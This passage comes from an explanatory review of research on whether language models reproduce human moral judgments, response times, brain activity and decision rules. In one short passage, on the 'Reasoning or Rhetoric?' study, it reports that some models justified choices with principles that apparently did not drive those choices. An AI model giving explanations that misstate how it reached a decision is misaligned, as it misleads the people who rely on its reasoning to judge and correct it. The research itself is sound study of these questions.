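| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

A model could reach a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 without taking the new wording into account. People's ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated 0.54 with other people's ratings of the originals, so repeating the human ratings of the originals would have scored 0.54. Neither GPT model did better. Llama's ratings of the original scenarios correlated 0.55 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, and rating the reworded versions instead raised its correlation by only 0.09. For Centaur the improvement was 0.05.

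Llama and Centaur changed their ratings more than the GPT models did, and their average change was over half as large as people's. Schröder and colleagues therefore tested these two models further, checking whether one regression line could predict a reworded scenario's rating from the original's rating for both people and the model. For both Llama and Centaur, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better.

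Centaur's extra training made little difference here, although it had clearly improved predictions on the Moral Machine. If that improvement came partly from less extreme probabilities, it wouldn't help the model respond to a change from "wrongfully" to "rightfully".

Schröder and colleagues think language models generalise to similar strings of words rather than to similar meanings. The prisoner and marathon examples fit this explanation well, but other pairs fit it less well. When a scenario changed from traps for stray cats to traps for rats, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose sharply, from −3.96 to −1.59, though people's rose further, from −2.78 to 1.24.

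### A retest with clearer scenarios

Some reworded scenarios are very odd. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, somebody closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions warned participants about strange behaviour, but it is hard to know what an average rating of such a scenario measures.

Danica Dillion, who led the 2023 study, and new co-authors have since argued that these scenarios account for much of the failure. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they asked people how confusing they found each scenario. The average was 2.70 for Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios and 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how to rate the reworded ones. Across four models, including GPT-5, the average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Adjusting for confusion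 reduced the difference to 0.63, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the gap has gone. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as before. As Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, the adjustment may also remove some real failures, because people tend to disagree about hard cases and models may do worse on them because they are hard. GPT-4o-mini was also more than five points out on a scenario that isn't confusing, releasing rightfully convicted prisoners.

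The researchers' own rewritten scenarios are better evidence for the models. The researchers rewrote 72 scenarios from the 2023 set, changing details such as how much harm or help the action caused, how vulnerable the person affected was, and whether the agent meant it, and then collected ratings from 727 Americans. The models' ratings correlated 0.97 to 0.98 with people's on the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 on the rewritten versions. The models' errors were not significantly larger on the rewritten versions.

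This result is more impressive the more the rewriting changed people's ratings. If people's ratings of the two versions correlated 0.54, as in the earlier study, a correlation of 0.9 would show that the models followed the changes closely. But if the two sets of ratings correlated 0.9, a model that ignored the rewriting would do about as well.

The models did less well on a different kind of question. Dillion and colleagues also tested them on 36 questions about family values from a 32-country survey whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated at 0.60 with the average answers in each country, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.50. The researchers then gave Llama seven facts about individual respondents, such as age, religion and education, and asked it to answer as each of them. Its answers correlated at 0.28 with what those people had said. The match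 can therefore be much weaker for individuals than for averages, though seven facts may be too few for a much better prediction.

### High correlations and wrong ratings

A correlation can also hide errors when the question stays the same. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations, which included moral, immoral and neutral ones. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

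One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used sixteen, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because the mean of hundreds of ratings can fall almost anywhere on a scale, whereas one person answering in whole numbers can use only a few values. The models' reliance on a few scores is therefore a problem if they are meant to stand in for a population, but it doesn't show that they are unlike a single participant.

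Exaggerated ratings are a fairly mild failure. If a model's ratings were always 1.3 times the human average, dividing them by 1.3 would correct them all. But which model looks best can depend on the measure of agreement. In Dillion and colleagues' retest, GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, 0.97, but Qwen-3's had a smaller average squared error (0.57 against 1.00).

### The same verdict with different motives

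Rescaling would not fix the failure that Wu and Dreher (2026) report in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They used a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague has been billing a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either says nothing, reports it within the hospital, tells a regulator or goes to a national newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated Dr Bauer's moral character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked five language models the same questions.

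The models ranked the four versions of Dr Bauer's character much as people did, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 in the comparison with the smaller group. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

The models and people differed on the motives. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer disclosed the fraud in any way instead of staying silent. "Hostility" here means wanting to harm the colleague.

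| | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a physician who spoke up and saw more sense of duty in the act, but they did not see a stronger wish to help others. Every model did, rating that wish 0.65 to 3.52 points higher. Rescaling cannot explain this difference, because people's ratings of the wish to help did not change. People also suspected more hostility, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or in different directions.

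People who attributed more hostility to Dr Bauer tended to judge Dr Bauer's character more harshly, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher warn against reading the link as a sequence of mental steps. Participants and models rated motives and character together, so the data don't show that either inferred a motive first and then used it to judge character. Many of the models' ratings were also at the top of the scale, which can distort the estimated link.

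Wu and Dreher do not claim to know why the models rate whistleblowers so favourably. They mention the training text, the later stages of training, how models interpret the prompt and differences in how they use the scale as possible reasons. They also tested only one story. The result still counts against a function match, because the models gave different answers from people to questions about the same case, a difference that asking only about character would have missed.

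### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Models can also change their answers when people don't. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report an example in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They first compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When it set a moral rule against the option with better consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or tendency to prefer doing nothing, than people did.

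In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues again found the omission bias. They also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Those models' decisions therefore depended on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it, even when the physical action was the same.

An experimenter who always words the question the same way can't separate omission bias from a bias towards "yes" or "no". Suppose a is a model's leaning towards acting and b is its leaning towards the word "yes", both in log-odds. The log-odds of acting are a + b when "yes" means acting, and a − b when "yes" means refraining. If the model acts 27% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second, then a + b = −1 and a − b = 0, so both a and b are −0.5. Without its bias against "yes", the model would act 38% of the time. A researcher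 who used only the first wording would attribute the whole gap between 27% and 50% to omission bias.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that biases in how earlier researchers had presented the options undermined previous findings about models' moral judgments. This concern applies equally to reports of a good match with human judgments and reports of a poor one.

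Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of moral scenarios also shifted people's judgments, though it shifted the models' more. A model whose answers never depended on the wording would therefore not match people either. A function match requires the model to respond to the same wordings as people do, and a preference for one pair of labels over another seems unlikely to meet that requirement unless people share it.

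### Families, strangers and suffering

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, dealt with the labelling problem by asking each question in three forms and two orders, ten times each, and averaging the 60 answers. They tested how models respond to changes that do affect people's moral judgments. In one of their dilemmas, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. They varied such dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's own family. They measured how much each change raised the probability that a model would choose to break the rule.

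Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who answered questions about 20 of the scenarios. Replacing strangers with family had the largest effect on people, raising the probability of breaking the rule by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. But most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefits.

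A model that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily change its answers as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority view, or with the lack of one, in 65% of the originals. Across scenarios, the rank correlation between its changes and people's was 0.28 for relationships, 0.40 for benefits and 0.50 for suffering. A much smaller model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed with people in only 35% of the originals, but its changes correlated more strongly with theirs for benefits (0.52) and suffering (0.61).

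These correlations are less informative than they look, because the human sample was small. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions of each scenario, about 33 answered each version. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then up to

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/33) = 0.12,

or 12 points, which is as large as the average effect of bringing in the family. Even a model that reproduced people's true changes perfectly would correlate only moderately with measurements this noisy. The difference between 12.2 and 8.3 points could also be due to chance. Sauter and Schirmer give good reason to test changes separately from first answers, but it would take a much larger survey to say which models change as people do.

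*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) suggests that a model's match with people also depends on the question it is asked. Six models read about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

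The models nearly always called reporting right, and the witness's relationship to the offender made little difference. Their predictions of what people would do varied far more, and they expected people to report a friend or relative less often. For example, when a witness's best friend was the burglar, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. When the question was about "you", the models' answers were closer to what they had called right than to what they had predicted people would do.

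So the models had learned something about how loyalty affects people but made little use of it in their own decisions. This doesn't yet show a mismatch with people, who also tend to describe a higher standard than they expect others to meet. To find one, a researcher would have to ask people all three questions, but the study's only human comparison was a pilot in which four people judged 80 cases.

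Dillion and colleagues found a similar difference when they studied disagreement. When they asked a model the same moral question 500 times, its answers varied much less than people's. When they asked it to estimate the spread of human answers, or the share of people who would choose each rating, it usually came much closer. The model's estimates therefore predict the population better than its repeated answers do, but they match a fact about people's judgments, which a pollster could also know without sharing any of those judgments.

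### Centaur without instructions and without a participant

Two groups have tested Centaur by changing its input. Neither used moral tasks, so their results apply to moral choice only by analogy.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) chose the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one version they removed the instructions, leaving only the record of what the participant had seen and done, and in another they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the choices, it still beat those models on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a participant's habit of repeating or alternating responses, and does not truly understand the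 instructions.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, because a model that can predict a choice without being given what the choice was about has found some pattern other than the participant's reasons. The J test is less convincing. Centaur had to predict people who had never received that order, and after a few responses other than J, it would have been clear from the record that they weren't following it. Ignoring the order was therefore the right way to predict them. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions on every task, so it made some use of them.

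Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked whether Centaur behaves like a person when it has no participant's choices to follow. When it does have a participant's earlier choices as input, it can predict the next one well by repeating the last, which has little to do with the task. Suppose a participant chooses the first of two slot machines for 55 rounds and then, because it has stopped paying, chooses the second for 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the same model plays by itself, it never switches from the first machine.

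Centaur had a milder form of this problem. The researchers had it play a game with two machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapped after 50 rounds. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama, which had been worse at predicting choices in this game, adapted better. The choices used in that prediction test came from a simulated learner, but a second game used human data. In that game, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one, and Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in a gambling game, but players can earn similar totals with different patterns of choice.

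The third task was a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on. Players have to work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model. When it played by itself, it made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

A more recent paper, *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested eight models on the game in which people explore more when they have more choices left. One was Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same data as Centaur. Minitaur predicted people's choices almost as well as a psychological model fitted to the game, but all eight models responded less than people did to having more choices left.

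In these games, a model can predict people's choices well without acting as they do, because each choice depends on the ones before. Moral Machine cases are unrelated, so a model of them has no earlier choices to copy within a case and no feedback to adapt to. The difference between predicting and acting would matter more for a series of decisions, like the repeated choices in the electric-shock experiment.

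### Which models the tests cover

Most of the models in the moral tests were not specifically trained on people's moral choices. Their failures are evidence against substituting a general language model for human participants, but they don't show how a model trained on a wide range of moral judgments would perform. Delphi was trained that way. Although it failed on some small changes, its success with most altered situations suggests that training on moral judgments can make a model sensitive to some of the details that matter.

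Researchers could not run most of these tests on the formulas and small networks fitted to the Moral Machine. Agrawal and colleagues' network, for example, has no input for a prisoner's guilt, a whistleblower's motive or a victim who belongs to the driver's family. Such a model could have a function match for the site's own cases but not for moral questions in general, because it can't take those questions as input. A researcher could test for the narrower match by leaving one kind of case out of the training data.

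The age of the language models also limits these findings, since most came out in 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5, one of the two worst performers on the reworded scenarios, is much older. Newer models seem better at predicting how people read a scenario. When Dillion and colleagues asked models to predict how confusing people would find each one, GPT-3.5's predictions correlated 0.31 with people's ratings and GPT-5's correlated 0.81. But better predictions don't necessarily bring a model's own judgments closer to people's. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept more strictly to moral rules than older ones and responded less to context, while newer open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, responded more to it.

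## Whether evidence beyond choices can show a shared process

A model could match every human choice and still reach its answers through different steps. Researchers therefore need evidence that would differ depending on whether the process is shared, such as how long each case takes or what happens when someone interferes with the process.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence has to be. In the earlier example, a model that had done well on a broad test was still three times as likely to share only people's function as to share their process too. Suppose a pattern of response times has an 80% chance of appearing if the model shares the process and a 20% chance if it shares only the function. Finding the pattern would change the odds of a shared process from 1:3 to 4:3. If the chance with only a shared function were 75% instead of 20%, the odds would rise only to about 1:2.8. Most of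 what researchers have found so far would be fairly likely whether or not the model shared people's process.

### Response times and uncertainty

Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict how long people take to respond. They relied on Hick's law, which says that response times rise with the uncertainty of a choice. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. With two options, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 prediction 0.47 bits, and a 99–1 prediction 0.08 bits. The researchers took nearly four million response times from the experiments in Psych-101 and predicted the logarithm of each time from the logarithm of the entropy. With Centaur's entropies, the regression explained 87% of the variance. It explained 75% with Llama's and 77% with those of the specialised psychological models.

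These percentages are conditional R² values, so they also include variance that the regression attributes to lasting differences between groups of responses, such as some participants being slower than others. Those differences exist whichever model supplies the entropies, so Centaur's lead of 10 to 12 points is more informative than the 87%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that the entropies come from the same probabilities as Centaur's choice predictions, so the result only restates how well Centaur fits people's choices. This goes slightly too far, because people's response times could have been unrelated to Centaur's entropies. But the objection is right about what the test measures, which is whether Centaur's probabilities are spread more evenly across the options when people find a choice difficult. Centaur doesn't take longer over those choices, because it calculates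 its probabilities in a single pass through the network, and the duration of that pass depends on the hardware and the amount of computation, however hard a person would find the question.

To test which steps people follow, researchers could compare dilemmas that are equally uncertain. Suppose Moral Machine visitors split 50–50 over two dilemmas, one with a single character on each side and one with five. The entropy is 1 bit in both, so Hick's law predicts the same response time. If people add up a value for every character, the larger dilemma should take longer, even after allowing for the time needed to look at the pictures. If they decide by whether the car has to swerve, the number of characters should make little difference.

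Binz and colleagues used the Moral Machine only to test Centaur's choice predictions, so their response-time test included no moral choices. Kim and colleagues' weighted sum had already passed a similar test on response times from the Moral Machine site. A formula with 18 weights and a network with 70 billion parameters can therefore both predict which choices take people longer, but they can't both work the way people do, at least at any detailed level of description.

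### How long a model reasons

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this text, counted in tokens, is a rough measure of effort that researchers can compare with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) summarises the best-known comparison, by de Varda and colleagues. The comparison covered seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive reasoning, but no moral tasks. Correlations between token counts and people's average response times were between 0.34 and 0.89.

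Comparisons of people's response times with the length of a model's reasoning have to account for the length of the question. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people chose between possible explanations, and their response times correlated 0.67 with question length. If the length of a model's reasoning correlated just as strongly with question length, it would correlate 0.67² ≈ 0.45 with people's response times even if the two had nothing else in common. The researchers therefore removed the effect of question length from both measures. For one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the remaining correlation was still highly significant.

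Models may have learned to write more about certain kinds of problem without judging the difficulty of each one. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two models on six reasoning tasks at three effort settings. The match between how much the models wrote and human response times was nearly the same at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the models acquire this match in training, although the statistical evidence for no difference between settings is weak.

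Davidson's own experiment comes closest to a moral case. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. The posts varied in their offensive language, topic, author, replies and number of likes. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

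For individual decisions, the correlation between models' reasoning length and people's response time was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of offensive language, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging alone can produce an increase this large. Suppose the type of language explains 4% of the variation in people's times and 64% of the variation in a model's reasoning length, and its effects on the two are exactly proportional. If nothing else connects them, the correlation for individual decisions is √(0.04 × 0.64) = 0.16. Averaging hundreds of decisions removes nearly all the other variation and brings the correlation close to 1. The high correlations therefore show that the same kinds of comparison are hard for people and models, but they leave most of the variation in individual response times unexplained.

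Davidson's explanation refers to mental steps. If only one post contains a serious slur, people can decide by that and ignore the rest, much as someone using take-the-best stops at the first expert who settles the question. If the posts are equally offensive, people have to consider other features. Summaries of the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same. This is better evidence than length alone, but any sensible system would use other features when the most important one is the same in both posts. Davidson accepts that systems with different internal processes can distribute their effort in similar ways, and does not claim a shared process. The participants were also applying a written policy, which may be easier than deciding for themselves what is right.

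A model's stated reasons are no more reliable as a record of how it reached a choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' explanations of moral dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning, where higher stages appeal to more abstract principles. The models reasoned at almost the same stages across six quite different dilemmas, while people's reasoning varies more with the case. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, so the principles they cited may have had little effect on those choices.

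People can also show that a case is difficult by declining to decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let people and language models express indecision about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models did so significantly less often. This difference, which a forced choice would have hidden, is evidence against a close match between those models and people. However, someone could presumably train a model to express indecision as often as people do without giving it anything like human hesitation.

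### Predicting brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing a version of the treasure game, each making 300 choices. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of scans to predict the region's activity from Centaur's, then tested it on a third block. The correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over regions, peaked at about 0.37. Centaur's activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did at every layer they compared, and much better than the variables of a psychological model of the game did.

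Centaur's advantage over the psychological model is hard to interpret because Centaur supplies far more variables, which let a regression fit many more patterns. The comparison with Llama is fairer because the two networks are the same size apart from Centaur's small adapters. So training on human choices made the network's activity a better predictor of brain activity in this game. In a second test, with scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, the gain over Llama was only 0.007 and was not significant at any single layer. The researchers ran that test mainly to check that the training had not reduced Llama's existing match with brain activity.

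A model can predict brain activity more accurately because it has some of the same information as the brain, even if it doesn't process that information in the same way. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press keys. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may be because Centaur predicts choices well. A model that can predict which key a person will press can also predict some of the brain activity involved in pressing it, regardless of how it predicts the key.

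Centaur also predicted activity in the nucleus accumbens better than Llama did. An earlier study had found a signal there for reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. This result is more interesting because many theories of learning depend on that difference. But the prediction error rises and falls with the reward itself, so a model that represented only whether the player had found treasure would predict some of the same activity without calculating any error.

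*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports two experiments as evidence that other models can come close to Centaur's results without its training. Neither comparison is fair to Centaur. In the first, five general language models predicted 300 choices in the treasure game. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had a loss of 0.54, against Centaur's 0.51. But the models had access to a file that listed which options would pay off on the current trial, which participants could not know before choosing. When the researchers removed that information, Llama 4 Maverick's loss rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, which is chance level.

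In the second experiment, the models wrote down a predicted level of activity for 14 brain regions at each decision. The average correlation with the human scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. These scores depend on ranking the regions correctly at a single moment, and the researchers had shown the models an example of a typical pattern. They aren't directly comparable with Centaur's 0.37, which depends on predicting how activity within a region changes from one moment to the next.

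Suppose three regions usually have activity levels of about 3, 2 and 1, with small changes between decisions. A model that always writes "3, 2, 1" will have a correlation close to 1 at each decision, although it predicts none of the changes. The paper acknowledges that its models may have been reproducing the example pattern and that the two sets of correlations are not comparable. The experiment shows that a high correlation with brain data can easily arise without a similar process, but not that Centaur's result arose this way.

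Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test for moral judgment in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used brain scans of people who had read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. They trained small language models on moral judgments, on the scans, or on both, and measured how well the models' activity predicted scans held back from training. Training on moral judgments lowered the average correlation from 0.173 to 0.145 for one model and from 0.271 to 0.266 for another. Training on both kinds of data did no better, and none of the changes was a significant improvement. The models also predicted activity in regions associated with moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a control.

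This comes close to testing whether training on moral answers makes a model's internal activity more like a person's, and the result is negative. But the evidence is weak, because the largest model had 864 million parameters, about 1% of Centaur's, and the scores varied enough to hide a small improvement. A larger model trained on more judgments might give a different result.

### Moral concepts inside a model

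Researchers can measure and change a network's internal activity directly, which is much harder to do with a person. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for five categories of moral concern from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

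A model's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yu and colleagues averaged the points for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. This gave a direction in the space for care, one of five for different moral categories. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category, and measured how far each post's activity lay along each direction. In the seven models without later training to follow instructions, all five directions separated the posts to some extent, though sometimes weakly. The researchers' minimum standard was that a randomly chosen post from the category should score higher than one from outside it more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

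Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to divide these broad directions into smaller parts. These networks approximate each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a large collection. In one Llama model, some features related to care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

All of this is correlational, and a model might represent a category without using it to answer moral questions. Posts about cruelty probably contain more sad words, for example, so a direction could separate them from other posts even if the model used it only to predict more sad words. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the activity while the models were answering a questionnaire about moral values:

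h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activity, v is the direction for a category, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the care direction made the models endorse care more strongly, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the intervention. When the researchers used only the ten features closest to a direction, the effect was larger than that of the whole direction in 17 of 20 tests.

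An intervention shows that the direction affects the answer. It doesn't show that the direction represents only care, since adding it also adds whatever is mixed in with it. Changing the moral directions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and general values. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared structure, because the shifts matched known links between moral and political views in people. The shifts could also mean that each direction includes much besides one moral concern.

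Even a precise direction for care would show only that a model represents a human category, which is not enough to establish that it shares a human process. The researchers chose the five categories in advance and built each direction from labelled examples. People write about care and loyalty in different ways, so distinguishing them helps a network predict text, however people make moral judgments. Yu and colleagues suggest that the separate directions support theories that morality has several parts over theories that reduce it to harm. This seems too strong, since they measured how models represent moral language.

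A process also includes how the categories are used. Someone who feels alarm at a harm and then overrides it must represent the harm, and so must someone who includes it in a weighted sum, so finding a direction for care doesn't show which of these processes is occurring. Yu and colleagues also tested questionnaires about general values rather than dilemmas in which values conflict. Goel and colleagues traced the order of steps inside a network trained on Moral Machine choices, but had no human measurements to compare it with.

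A stronger test would compare the effects of similar interventions on people and models. Conway and Gawronski found that distraction reduced people's concern for outcomes without affecting their aversion to causing harm. If disrupting one part of a model had the same selective effect across many dilemmas, that would be evidence that the model's process is divided similarly. Rival theories of human judgment would still differ on what the parts are. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which Karami, Zandi and Hatami claim that moral representations in language models align with human brain activity, but such an alignment would be ambiguous in the same way as Centaur's.

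### Building human rules into the model

A researcher can also build a model that can only follow the kinds of rules people say they use. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, did this for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The rules came from interviews in which Keswani and co-authors asked people how they made such decisions. Some interviewees considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a patient with three children had no advantage over a patient with one. Others counted the features favouring each patient and chose the patient with more. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might have different priorities.

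Interviews can suggest processes that nobody would have guessed from the choices. They can't confirm them, because people may describe a rule they approve of and use another. Cousins and colleagues therefore needed a model that could learn such rules from choices. It works in two stages. It first converts each feature of a patient into a score, using a separate rule for each feature, and then compares the totals:

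P(choose patient 1) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − hᵢ(x₂ᵢ)]).

Here x₁ᵢ is the value of feature i for patient 1, hᵢ is the rule that turns it into a score, and σ converts the difference into a probability, usually with the logistic function. If every hᵢ multiplies its feature by a weight, this is the standard weighted sum. But hᵢ can be a threshold or a curve that flattens out. In a more complex version, the rule for one feature can depend on the value of another.

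Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about how choices relate to each other. One is that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference. Another is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C. Under the logistic rule, a score difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. If A beats B and B beats C by that much, the difference between A and C is 2, and the probability of choosing A over C must be 88%. The researchers acknowledge that real people sometimes break these assumptions. They describe the result as a model of how a person would ideally decide, so it may leave out some of how people actually decide.

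One test of whether the model could recover a known process used 1,000 choices from each of five simulated deciders. One decider gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses. Suppose patient A has three dependents, would gain 10 years and has waited two years, while patient B has no dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited eight. A gets one point and B gets two, so the decider chooses A 16% of the time. If A had one dependent instead of three, the probability would be the same.

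The two-stage model learned this pattern. Its score for dependents jumped between none and one, and its score for waiting time jumped at about six years. A logistic model with one weight per feature can't represent either jump, yet it predicted 74% of this decider's choices, compared with 76% for the two-stage model. It would be hard to tell from a two-point difference in accuracy that one model had the wrong rules.

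The recovery was incomplete, though. The decider gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, however many more. If three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years, the point difference between any two of them is 1. In the two-stage model, the difference between 5 and 15 years has to equal the sum of the other two differences, so the model can't reproduce this rule exactly. It can learn human-like rules for judging each patient separately, but it can only approximate a rule that depends on comparing them.

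For real people, Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in two studies, one with 15 participants and one with 40. The table gives average accuracy on choices held back from training.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
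| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | not tested |

The two-stage model clearly outperformed logistic regression for the simulated deciders, who followed rules like those built into it, but barely did so for real people. Perhaps few participants used thresholds, or the choices they faced seldom revealed them. The drift-diffusion model, in which a preference builds up until it is strong enough to trigger a choice, also used participants' response times. It predicted choices slightly less well than logistic regression, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer its account of the process either.

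The fitted rules are more informative than the scores. In one participant's model, the number of dependents mattered little beyond whether a patient had any, past crimes had no effect, and years of life gained counted only when a patient had no dependents. A researcher could check these rules by asking the participant or by designing new cases around the supposed threshold. Cousins and colleagues inferred the rules from the participant's choices and say the method still needs studies with users. Until someone checks them, such rules are good hypotheses about how a person decides.

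A person's rules may also change. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al.), which supplied the kidney data, found that the fitted models changed between sessions. Unstable answers also lower the noise ceiling. Suppose someone chooses the same patient in 90% of repetitions of each case, with the other 10% varying at random. Two answers to the same case will then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%. If a logistic model reached that ceiling, a model with the person's real rules could not do better.

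Repeated sessions could still help identify a process. If the weight someone gave to waiting time changed between sessions but the threshold stayed at six years, the threshold would look like a stable part of how that person decides. If the threshold also changed or disappeared, a model that included it would describe at most one session.

The table lists what each kind of evidence can rule out and how much of it exists for moral choices.

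| Evidence | What it can rule out | Does it exist for moral choices? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human response times | Processes that predict the wrong cases to be slow | Yes, for the Moral Machine and kidney allocation, but not in Centaur's test |
| Length of a model's reasoning | A claim that the model's effort follows human difficulty | Hate-speech moderation comes closest |
| Brain activity | A claim that the model's activity carries the same information as a brain region | Yes, but the test of moral training used small, older models |
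| Changes to a model's internal activity | The idea that a concept inside the model has no effect on its answers | Yes, for questionnaires about moral values |
| Recovery of known rules | Fitting methods that miss a rule when it is there | Yes, for simulated kidney decisions |
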